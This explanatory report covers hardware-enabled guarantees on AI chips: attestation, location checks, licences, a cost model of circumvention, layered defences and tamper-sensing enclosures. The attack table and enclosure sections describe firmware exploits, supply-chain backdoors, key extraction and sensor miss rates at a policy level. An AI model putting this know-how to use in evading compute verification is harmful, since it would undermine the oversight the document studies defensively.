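# Defending hardware-enabled guarantees on AI chips: tampering, supply chains and layered protection

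## What hardware-enabled guarantees are and why chip-level protection is not enough

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a claim about an AI chip's use, or a limit on that use, backed by a mechanism in the chip or attached to it. Proposed applications range from export control, where a company would show that its chips are still in the country it bought them for, to treaties under which rival states would show each other what they are and are not training. Much of the engineering is needed, and most of the doubt about it arises, because the chip's owner often has a motive to defeat the mechanism and usually has the chip in its own building.

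### Chips, servers and data centres

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic, mostly matrix multiplication, used to train and run AI models. Fast memory beside it holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A server combines several AI chips with ordinary processors that manage them and network cards that connect them to other servers, and a data centre links large numbers of servers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of Nvidia's NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 AI chips. Each of its trays holds four AI chips, two ordinary processors and four network cards. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, and the run had 466 interruptions over 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones, so technicians need regular access to the machines, which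 makes them harder to seal.

Chips are easier for regulators to control than the other inputs to AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced.

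### Three examples

The simplest guarantee is a location claim. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect the method to usually narrow a chip's position to a country, though a landmark very close to the chip could locate it much more precisely.

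A signed statement about a training run is more ambitious. The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model is a rough proxy for what the model can do. In the scheme Petrie and colleagues describe, each device issues a "receipt" for its share of the work. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP, their receipts combine into a single receipt for X + Y + Z, which can then be reduced to a statement that the total was less than some limit L. A regulator learns that the developer stayed under the limit without having to learn anything else about the model.

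An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to keep running at full capability. An authority can switch the chip off by declining to renew the licence. Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block a command to stop.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

All three guarantees rely on the same cryptographic method, digital signatures. A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder of the private key uses it and a message to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to exactly that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. With a well-chosen scheme, nobody knows a practical way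 to compute the private key from the public key.

A chip can hold a private key in protected storage while its manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so that a signature identifies one device. Attestation is a signed statement by the device about its identity and the software it is running, which a verifier compares with an approved version. The comparison is reliable only if the component that measured the software is sound and the key that signed the report is still secret. Engineers call these two the root of trust because all later checks on the device assume they are intact. An attacker who copies the private key out of the chip can use any computer to produce validly signed reports of training runs that never happened.

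### Verification and enforcement

Verification lets a chip's user prove to another party what the chip did. If the proof is missing or shows a violation, that party still has to notice and respond. Enforcement makes the forbidden operation fail on the chip. The location claim and the training statement are verification, and the operating licence is enforcement, but the same measurement can often serve either purpose. For example, a chip could switch to a restricted mode whenever it cannot confirm that it is near an approved landmark. Petrie and colleagues also describe an option between the two, called a binding commitment, in which an owner voluntarily locks its chips to a rule for a fixed period and can prove to others that it has done so.

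How strong the physical protection must be depends on which of the two a scheme is for. An owner who wants to break a rule while appearing to keep it is called a covert adversary. False claims help this owner only as long as others believe them, so a tamper-evident enclosure, which leaves signs of intrusion that an inspector can find, is a serious obstacle. The owner might open one device without being noticed, but opening thousands would leave thousands of damaged enclosures for random inspections to find, and a delay of some weeks before inspection would matter little. Petrie and Aarne therefore regard tamper evidence as sufficient for verification.

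An overt adversary, an owner willing to break the rules openly, does not care whether an inspector later finds the seal broken, because by then it has a chip that runs without restrictions. Enforcement therefore needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects the intrusion and reacts by itself before the attacker can disable the rule-checking. The response must permanently disable the chip as well as erase its secret keys, because erasing the keys only stops the chip from signing false claims, and an owner who no longer makes claims does not need signatures.

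Tamper response makes a device more complex, because it needs sensors that run continuously, a battery to power them when the main power is off, and a self-destruct mechanism that almost never triggers by mistake. Tamper evidence probably needs neither a battery nor self-destruction, but it only works if someone inspects the device. It is also a poor defence when a single success is enough, for example when a thief can get a copy of a model's weights by opening one device.

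### The flexHEG design

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine a small auditable computer, called the guarantee processor, with a secure enclosure around both the processor and the AI chip. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple originated the concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part report, dated April 2025, that develops it in detail.

In the more robust version of the design, data and instructions pass through an interlock, a component on the only route into the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne favour this position because an attacker can more easily feed false readings to a sensor off that route. The interlock could be part of the chip or, for existing chips, a replacement network card. An interlock closer to the chip has to handle more data. They estimate, to an order of magnitude, that encrypting the traffic between an Nvidia H100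 and its neighbours would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%.

The guarantee processor monitors this flow. In one of several possible schemes, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random portion of the results to catch false declarations. The guarantee processor can be far smaller than the chip it monitors. For example, repeating the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's power.

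The next step is to check the computation against a rule, and even counting operations takes some care. Suppose device A performs 2,000 operations and passes its result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and passes the result back. If each device kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's operations, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. In the proposed design, each device instead keeps a list with one entry per contributing device and attaches it to whatever it sends. When a device receives a list, it keeps the higher figure for each entry. For a million devices, the list takes about 30 megabytes. A developer could still cheat by bringing in the output of an earlier run as new "training data", so outside material would need an auditor's confirmation or a long enforced delay.

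If the workload passes, the guarantee processor signs a certificate, which the owner can give to a regulator or a treaty partner. If the device is configured for enforcement, the processor also blocks workloads that fail. The rules can change only through updates that enough of the designated parties have signed.

The secure enclosure protects the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Its tamper response works independently of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Neither the enclosure nor the guarantee processor provides much protection alone. An attacker who gets inside the enclosure can alter the processor's inputs or try to extract its key, and even a flawless enclosure can't fix a loophole in the processor's rules.

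### What exists and what does not

Most of the necessary technologies exist in some form, but usually in smaller devices or designed to resist weaker attackers. The table is based on Petrie and Aarne's April 2025 survey.

| Part | Existing technology | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and attestation | Trusted execution environments (hardware-isolated areas meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator) in Intel, AMD and Arm processors; Nvidia's version for AI chips, then in early access for single servers | Automatically checked records of training runs across many servers |
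| Guarantee processor | Security processors with open designs, such as OpenTitan; programmable network cards | An auditable processor on the AI chip's data path that checks rules about workloads |
| Secure enclosure | Tamper-responsive modules for cryptographic processors, from IBM and Private Machines | An enclosure for AI chips that lets out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip |
| Operating licence | Firmware (a device's built-in low-level code) that runs only with the manufacturer's signature | Firmware that stops the chip when its licence expires |

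Nvidia did not claim that its version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power consumption from outside and is far from being a sealed device with an interlock.

Location checking is further along. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence, a tracking tool it introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Late in 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool to verify which chips they have and where they are. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Chip Security Act, then a bill in Congress, which would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and notify the government of suspected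 diversion, the movement of chips to unauthorised places or users.

All of these measures are forms of verification. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that the Act would locate a diverted chip without disabling it. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify its operating licence before connecting.

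### The case for defences outside the chip

The original idea, presented in the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), was that compliance checks on the chip would remove the need for central chip registers, location tracking and human inspections. Because the checks would replace these defences, it had to be infeasible to bypass them without disabling the device, even with highly sophisticated tampering.

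By April 2025 Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, had given this up for early versions. They found it implausible that anyone could justify so much confidence in a technology before it had seen wide use, and concluded that occasional physical inspections were probably a practical necessity. Inspectors have to know who owns the chips and where they are, so inspections bring a register with them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, spell out what a scheme without a register would require:

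- every device is perfectly tamper-proof and disables itself irreparably when someone tampers with it;
- the mechanism can always block violations, so that nobody has to deter them with the threat of punishment;
- unequipped chips, meaning AI chips without any guarantee mechanism, give no cause for concern.

They accept that the world might reach that point eventually, but think it very unlikely by the time anyone first seriously relies on flexHEGs.

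The evidence on tamper-proofing is thin and mostly discouraging. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the best modules now on sale, although researchers did break an older IBM one. But the makers publish little about their defences, so the absence of known breaks is weak evidence of security, and Petrie and Aarne judge that state attackers could probably get through any current enclosure. They cannot say what resources this would take per device. The amount matters a great deal, because an attack that took a month of laboratory work per chip would be impractical against a fleet of 100,000 chips but practical for stealing one model.

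Chips also cannot block every violation, because some cannot be detected from inside the chip. A model that searches software for security holes performs the same computation whether its user means to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also train several models separately, each under the limit, and then run them as modules of one larger system, although Petrie and colleagues expect some loss of performance. A device configured only for verification blocks no violations, and its user can stop supplying proofs at any time. The other parties can respond only if they know whose chips have stopped reporting.

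Unequipped chips seem to be the hardest of the three problems to solve, because improving flexHEG devices has no effect on chips that lack them. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it would take one to four years to build the mechanism into all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, or longer if growth in computing power slows. A state with its own chip industry could also resume making unequipped chips at any time. Unequipped chips are not a concern if the aim is narrow, such as proving what happened in one data centre, but Aarne and Petrie expect most real policy goals to require some assurance about other actors.

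These gaps call for different remedies. Supervised manufacturing and inspections are meant to find tampering that the enclosure did not prevent. A register links a violation to an owner, while a census of older chips and intelligence work on secret data centres address hardware outside the scheme. Some of these outer defences still depend on the chip. A location check is reliable only if the identity key has not left the device, and refusing to renew a licence has no effect if the owner has removed the mechanism that requires one. Inspectors with lists of serial numbers and analysts with satellite images do not rely on the chip's cryptography, so their evidence remains usable when the chip's protection has failed.

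The original design would have kept authorities from knowing who owned each device and where it was, to protect against surveillance and abuse of power. The outer defences give up that protection because they include a register. Petrie and colleagues also concede that inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work might make flexHEGs unnecessary between states that trust each other enough. The technology would then be useful mainly between rival states, which are also the attackers best able to open the enclosure.

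## Who would attack, how many chips they need, and how layers of defence add up

An attacker can defeat a hardware-enabled guarantee by opening the enclosure, but for many purposes this is a poor method because they must repeat the work on every chip. A software flaw works on every chip that runs the software. This difference matters more when the attacker needs more chips.

### Classes of attack

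Petrie and Aarne list six classes of attack on flexHEG devices. The cost column in the table shows only how the cost of each attack scales with the number of chips, because there is no complete flexHEG device on which to measure actual prices.

| Attack | Access it needs | How the cost scales | Result | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a firmware flaw | Ability to send data or commands to the device | High to find, almost nothing per chip | The attacker controls the rule-checking or its reports | The firmware has no exploitable errors |
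| Exploiting a badly specified rule | Ordinary use of the chip | Research, and perhaps some lost performance | A forbidden workload passes as a permitted one | The rule covers everything its authors meant to forbid |
| Physical tampering | Possession of the chip and laboratory equipment | The attacker pays again for each chip | For example, a reset operation counter | The enclosure reveals or stops the intrusion |
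| Backdoor added in design or manufacture | An insider at the designer or factory | High once, almost nothing per chip | A hidden weakness in a whole batch or design | The finished devices match a sound design |
| Secret changes to a cluster | Control of the data centre's connections | A few extra devices | Supposedly separate clusters work as one | The declared connections are the only ones |
| Attack on the authorising body | The systems or staff that hold its keys | High once, almost nothing per chip | The attacker can issue valid permissions | Only the designated parties can sign |

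Physical tampering is the only class of attack whose cost rises steeply with the number of chips, and the main one that a stronger enclosure would make more expensive.

Aarne and Petrie instead sort attacks by where the attacker gets usable chips. The attacker could corrupt the factory, tamper with devices inside a known data centre, or divert devices to a secret one and tamper with them there. Diversion gives the attacker time and privacy, but an inspector may notice that the devices are missing. Tampering in a known data centre leaves every device in place, but it must leave no trace that the next inspection would find.

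Attackers could also avoid flexHEG devices. A state could secretly manufacture powerful chips without the mechanism, or someone could stockpile enough legal unequipped chips to build a large cluster. Stockpiling is hard to police because each purchase may be lawful even though the resulting cluster breaks a rule.

### Who the attackers are

The American think tank CNAS (2024) distinguished covert adversaries, overt adversaries and a minimally adversarial setting, in which attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. O'Gara and colleagues adopted the same scheme.

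A company under domestic rules is a covert adversary. Petrie and Aarne expect the risk of whistleblowers to limit a plot to a few trusted employees. If inspections are random, these employees could tamper crudely with only as many devices as the company could plausibly report lost. A firmware flaw would suit them better, since the company could deny having known about it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise expects companies to attack software and licence checks more than silicon. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with most of these attacks if manufacturers enforce them properly.

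A smuggler wants chips to work where the rules forbid them, and needs secrecy only until the chips are beyond the reach of the authorities. A broken seal hardly matters after that. Ansari puts well-resourced non-state groups in a middle tier, able to buy equipment for inferring secret keys from a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage to make a licence check fail. Ansari expects these groups to attack selected chips rather than process them on an industrial scale.

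One proposed answer is to make attackers do much more physical work on each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security blocks, each of which separately checks that the chip has permission to run. At no more than 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for the countermeasures that smartcards and payment terminals need. Adding more blocks also doesn't protect against a logical flaw in their design if they all share it.

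A state that cheats secretly has far more to spend. The threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for states spending billions of dollars to subvert verification. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists at work, and note that the state may have helped to design or manufacture the devices. It could, for example, steer the enclosure towards a design that a particular laser attack defeats, and the other parties might find it very hard to rule out such a weakness. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because one backdoor can affect a whole production run.

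A state that openly breaks a treaty no longer has to hide its laboratories. Petrie and Aarne suggest it might put thousands of experts to work and could set up a systematic process for disabling the mechanism in chip after chip. But Ansari finds it economically implausible even for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually.

The disagreement seems to depend on what the experts discover. Editing a circuit with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, requires scarce equipment and skilled operators for every chip. But the laboratory work might reveal a simpler method that technicians could repeat. If a workbench could process one chip a day, 10,000 chips would take 27 years on one bench and 100 days on 100 benches. Ansari's argument is convincing for circuit editing, but it doesn't show that every successful attack on an enclosure would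 be that laborious.

When someone tries to steal model weights, the chip's owner is a defender. The thief may be an outsider attacking a data centre that serves a model to users, or a rogue employee at the site where the model is being trained. Neither needs to remove any restrictions on the chips.

### How many chips each aim takes

Aarne and Petrie write that the number of devices an attacker must compromise depends on the attacker's goal. One may be enough to take a powerful model out of the protected system. A few would allow forbidden fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) or forbidden deployment, though serving more users would take more devices. Breaking rules on the development of new models requires a large number.

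Published training runs indicate the scale of these categories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips over 56 days, about an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama 3. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what frontier developers were using by early 2025. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to work that Ansari cites. For a model like V3, that would mean about 20 chips or fewer for the same 56 days, and these could go missing from a company's records more easily than 2,048.

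An attacker can also need to compromise fewer chips if the rule limits the size of a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues describe training split between supposedly separate clusters, with a few compromised devices carrying the combined updates between them. The attacker then has to modify only those devices, not the thousands of other chips. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken cluster limits further, though O'Gara and colleagues expect them to have less effect on licences and location checks.

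Small operations are also hard for the outer defences to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Methods that rely on sampling and approximate measurement may not distinguish a small violation from noise, and few people need to know about a small deployment, so there are few potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think that only security features on the chip and devices that intercept its network traffic might verify compliance in small deployments. Defence therefore depends more on the chip's own protection when an attacker needs fewer chips.

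### When an attack pays

A simple cost model brings these factors together. Let G be the attacker's gain from success, P the probability of detection and L the penalty that follows. The attack has a fixed cost F, such as the cost of finding a flaw or equipping a laboratory, and a further cost m for each of n chips. It pays on average when

(1 − P)G − PL − F − nm > 0.

The first term is the gain multiplied by the chance of getting away with it, and the second is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

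In an example with purely illustrative numbers, a company wants to remove a usage limit from 10,000 chips. Success would be worth $500 million to the company, and discovery would cost it $1 billion. It could look for a software flaw or develop a method of physical modification, either of which would cost $20 million. Using the software flaw would cost nothing more per chip, while physical modification would cost another $20,000 per chip, or $200 million for all 10,000.

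| Method | Average result if P is 10% | Average result if P is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | $330 million gain | $30 million gain |
| Physical modification | $130 million gain | $170 million loss |

At a 10% risk of detection, a cost of $20,000 per chip does not deter the company; it would take $33,000. At a 30% risk, $3,000 is enough. Raising the chance of detection by 20 percentage points therefore deters the company as much as adding $30,000 to the cost of modifying each chip. This is the main economic argument for combining an imperfect enclosure with inspections.

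The two methods would probably carry different risks too, because opening ten thousand enclosures leaves a lot of evidence, while a software exploit may leave none. The fairest comparison is therefore perhaps between a $330 million gain from a software attack and a $170 million loss from a physical one. In this example, a software attack stays profitable until P reaches 32%.

#### The price of an uncontrolled chip

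An attacker can also avoid having to defeat flexHEG by buying chips that lack it. Nvidia's most advanced chips don't have flexHEG, and US rules restrict their sale in China, so the grey market there gives some idea of the price. In April 2026 a server with eight B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, which draws on Reuters' industry sources. That is roughly $69,000 per chip in the United States and $125,000 in China, including each chip's share of the server.

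The price of an uncontrolled chip limits how much a stronger enclosure can achieve. An owner of equipped chips who would have to pay more than $125,000 to modify each one could buy smuggled chips instead, so hardening the enclosure beyond that point would not stop that owner. For an attacker who must first buy the equipped chip at the US price, the limit is the difference between the two prices, about $56,000. Both limits are well above the $20,000 in the example, but nobody has established the real value of m, so they can only be used to judge an enclosure once someone has tested it.

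The limit changes with market prices. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million by late November 2026, five to six times the US price. That is up to $425,000 per chip for an eight-chip server. Successful action against smuggling raises these prices and makes tampering relatively more attractive, so the enclosure has to be stronger. Older chips can still be a cheap alternative for modest aims. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) put five-year-old A100 servers at up to $82,000, even after their price had tripled.

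#### Where the formula needs changing

The formula assumes that the attacker is caught early enough to lose the gain. But a developer caught after training has finished may still have the model. If the attacker keeps G even when caught, the condition becomes G − PL − F − nm > 0. An attacker who physically modifies chips at a 30% detection risk would then lose $20 million on average instead of $170 million, so early detection deters much more than late detection, even if the penalty is the same.

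A state that breaks a treaty openly chooses to make P equal to 1. It goes ahead if G − L − F − nm is positive, so an inspection that reveals the violation adds nothing to deterrence unless other states can impose a large penalty. G is also harder to estimate in this case, because the state may want a military advantage that it would not trade for money. Every attacker acts on its own estimate of P, so a good inspection system will not deter one that wrongly believes the system is weak.

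### How layers of defence add up

Defence in depth means using several protections so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole system. If the layers are independent, the chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their miss rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why critical systems rely on multiple safeguards. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases, compared with once in a hundred for a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

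Suppose an attestation check, a location check and an inspection each have an independent 70% chance of detecting a violation. Each misses 30% of violations, so all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, and at least one detects the other 97.3%.

The combined detection rate falls if the layers share a weakness. An attacker who has copied a device's secret key might pass both the attestation check and the location check, and one who corrupts the register of chips could send inspectors to the wrong devices. If there is a 10% chance of a compromise that makes all three layers fail together, the detection rate becomes 0.9 × 97.3%, or 87.6%. The chance of a miss rises from 2.7% to 12.4%, and most of it comes from the shared failure. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, makes the same point about protecting the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator: even an unlikely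 common cause can dominate the probability that several barriers fail together.

With a 10% common failure, no number of similar layers can raise detection above 90%. There are better ways to spend the money:

| Change to the three layers | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 87.6% |
| Add a fourth 70% layer with the same shared weakness | 89.3% |
| Halve the chance of common failure to 5% | 92.4% |
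| Add a fourth 70% layer that does not share the weakness | 96.3% |

A new layer's dependencies can matter more than its accuracy. A fourth cryptographic check that relies on the same key as the first three would add less than two percentage points, while an equally accurate source of intelligence about secret projects would add almost nine.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers for international agreements: security features on the chip, network taps that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They call the six "largely independent", which seems fair for the set as a whole, since stealing a chip's key would not stop a whistleblower from coming forward. Some pairs look less independent. For example, a state that chooses only loyal people for a secret project weakens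 both whistleblower programmes and interviews. The technical layers also still need substantial research, and Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to get round them until that research advances.

Miss rates can also be multiplied only if the layers cover the same violation. Baker and colleagues break verification into tasks, including accounting for the use of known data centres and making sure there are no secret ones. A cheater will exploit the task with the weakest coverage. If three layers catch 97.3% of violations in known data centres but the only defence against secret data centres catches 40%, the cheater's chance of being caught is 40%. Adding sensors to the known data centres will not raise it. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a cheater combines several kinds of violation, each perhaps too small to stand out.

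All of these detection rates are assumptions, and real estimates can be badly wrong even in mature engineering. Sakharov recounts that after an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, helium escaped at a substantially higher rate than in the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis. The arithmetic is useful for comparing designs and finding shared weaknesses, but not for establishing that a verification system has a precise detection rate such as 96.3%.

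### How secure is secure enough?

Petrie and Aarne consider a flexHEG system secure enough if circumventing it would not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. Ansari wants circumvention to cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and tampering by states to leave evidence that others can find. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

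This is a sensible standard for domestic regulation, where an authority can tolerate occasional violations and punish them. It is less adequate when a single violation can cause the harm. For example, one thief can copy a model, and a treaty may collapse if one major state trains a forbidden model. If AI systems become more valuable, G rises and so does the required strength, but enclosures already in data centres stay as they are.

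Petrie and Aarne mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as one of the larger known corporate deceptions of this type. They say dozens of employees helped modify vehicles to pass emissions tests they should have failed. That fits poorly with their expectation that fear of whistleblowers would limit a company's plot to a few trusted people, and dozens of engineers could do a lot of work on firmware. The cheat was also in software, so extending it to another car cost almost nothing. In the cost model, m was close to zero and the company presumably thought P was low, so the prospect of a large penalty did not stop it.

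The paper's other example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which it describes as an agreement between the Soviet Union and the United States in which impromptu inspections made secret violations harder, although verification was imperfect. But the convention is multilateral and has no formal verification regime, so any deterrence from inspections would have had to come from arrangements outside it. The Soviet Union also ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. The convention is therefore poor evidence that imperfect verification deters states. It better supports the concern that a state may cheat when it sees a large gain and little risk of getting caught.

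## The sealed enclosure around the chip

The secure enclosure is the main way to raise m, the cost of physically modifying one chip in the cost model above. Manufacturers have built such enclosures around cryptographic processors for decades. The existing products would need substantial changes to work for AI chips, because AI chips give off far more heat than these processors and technicians need to replace them when they fail.

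### Sensing an intrusion

The main sensing methods differ in speed and in whether they work without power.

| Method | What it measures | Response time | Battery needed when unplugged? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductive mesh | Resistance or capacitance of tracks in the enclosure wall | Around milliseconds | Yes | Difficult to make; no resealing after repairs |
| Radio | Changes in radio echoes inside a metal case | 250 to 700 milliseconds per reading in a prototype | Yes | Blind regions; disturbance from fans and temperature |
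| Enclosure PUF | Manufacturing variations in the wall, which yield a secret key | Possibly seconds, at start-up | No | Ageing, measurement noise, very small holes |
| Light, temperature, voltage and radiation sensors | Conditions inside the enclosure | Fast for light and voltage, slower for temperature | Yes | Each detects only one kind of disturbance |

A conductive mesh is a thin track that winds back and forth through the enclosure wall. A monitoring circuit measures the track's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge). A drill that cuts the track interrupts the current, and one that connects two neighbouring turns lowers the resistance. A fine enough tool could pass through the gaps between turns undetected.

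Meshes react quickly but are difficult to make. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes IBM's manufacturing process as a series of intricate steps with intensive quality control. Mesh covers and envelopes were once widely used, but *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) lists them as discontinued, so designers of AI enclosures may not be able to buy them ready-made.

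#### Radio sensing

Staat and colleagues tested an alternative that can cover a whole server. They put two antennas inside a metal case and recorded the strength of the signal between them at 500 frequencies. Anything that enters the case changes the echoes. If a is the present strength at one frequency and b is the strength in an earlier reference reading, the deviation is

d = 1 − 2ab/(a² + b²).

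The value d is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the strength has doubled. The system averages d over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles as thin as 0.1 mm once they were 16 mm inside. A working server was harder to monitor because fans and temperature changes also alter the echoes. The researchers recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. A robot then repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep for ten days while the server's workload rose and fell. The system usually detected the needle, but sometimes missed it because the readings overlapped with those from normal operation. The test included only 117 of the 170 positions that a needle could reach, mostly because the antennas covered the others poorly.

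Each reading took 250 milliseconds with laboratory equipment and 700 milliseconds with radio chips costing less than $5. The prototype averaged ten readings, so a result based entirely on new readings would take about 2.5 seconds with the laboratory equipment or 7 seconds with the radio chips. That is fast enough to detect someone dismantling a server, but perhaps too slow to stop a quick attack on a secret key.

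*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest experiment. The researchers inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm into a working desktop computer at 250 positions. Radio sensing with 7 GHz of bandwidth detected every insertion. In a 20 MHz band, which would cause fewer conflicts with radio regulations, it missed 77.2%. The researchers also fitted a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings, and tried 50 random combinations, which gave miss rates from 36% to 70% at the same frequency. They report that a computer can find a good combination without knowing anything about the attack, by looking for one that weakens the received signal.

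The panel also defends against false signals. Staat and colleagues assumed that no attacker could predict the echoes inside a particular computer. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues consider this too optimistic, since a determined attacker could build or simulate a copy. Changing the reflectors unpredictably makes the copy much less useful. But the computer needs a reference reading for every combination it uses, so the attacker faces far fewer than the 2<sup>64</sup> combinations the panel could theoretically produce.

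These miss rates are for an alarm threshold set at the largest deviation the researchers saw without a needle. That threshold gives no false alarms in the experiment's data, but this provides little idea of how many would occur over several years in a data centre.

#### Enclosures that produce their own key

Meshes and radio sensors stop working when they lose power, for example if a battery runs out while a chip is in transit. An enclosure PUF protects the device even when it is off. When the device is first set up, a circuit measures the capacitances between electrodes in a foil wrapped around the device. These differ slightly from one foil to the next, and the circuit turns them into a secret key that encrypts the device's important data. The key disappears when the device is switched off, and the circuit rebuilds it at the next start-up by measuring the foil again. If someone has drilled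 through the foil in the meantime, the measurements should produce the wrong key and the data should stay unreadable.

Rebuilding the key may take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne recommend pairing the PUF with active sensing, whose reaction time can be closer to milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the same circuit can do both jobs, first rebuilding the key, then continuously monitoring the foil and deleting the key if it detects an intrusion.

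The hardest part of the design is distinguishing damage from ordinary variation. Temperature and age affect the measurements, and *Physical unclonable functions* (2019), a CCC talk by a researcher who works on these enclosures, lists both as drawbacks. The circuit therefore has to correct small errors to get the same key each time. But *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) points out that error correction can also undo the changes caused by a drill.

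The paper's solution is a code that corrects normal variation but leaves an attacker who has damaged the foil with too little information to recover the key. In a simulation, a foil with 306 bits of secret variation provided 100 bits of security. An attacker making a billion billion guesses per second would need about 40,000 years to try all 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities. The result depends on how much damage the attacker does. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) notes that a large enough drill disturbs a significant part of the foil and spoils the key, so the main concern is very fine needles and drills.

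PUFs are better at protecting secrets than at enforcing rules. A PUF can stop a chip from running after an intrusion only if its key encrypts something the chip needs, such as its firmware. An attacker with one unencrypted copy of the firmware could get every opened chip running again, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The key is also vulnerable while the chip uses it, because it passes through wires and temporary storage that an attacker might read with a probe or laser. Designers could arrange these parts so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

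#### Other sensors

Sensors for light, temperature, voltage and radiation can detect attacks that leave the enclosure intact or get through it unnoticed. Light inside the enclosure suggests an opening, and an abnormal voltage may indicate an attempt to disrupt the chip's start-up checks. Temperature is hard to interpret in an AI server because its normal heat output changes with the workload.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a distributed network of sensors, each able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one component. But the sensors' false alarms add up. If 20 sensors each gave a false alarm once in 1,000 years, the enclosure would give one about every 50 years.

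### Reacting to an intrusion

The first response to tampering is to erase the secret keys and any confidential data, as some commercial security modules already do. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the erased material could include a key the AI chip needs to start up.

Someone also has to find out about the intrusion so that nobody trusts the device again. Petrie and Aarne propose that every device should frequently send an "all OK" signal and that investigators should check any device that stops. If the device signs the signal with its secret key, erasing the key automatically ends the signal. Attackers can't hide the intrusion by blocking the signal, because a missing signal is what prompts the check. But broken chips and network failures also stop the signal, so investigators would have to check many innocent cases.

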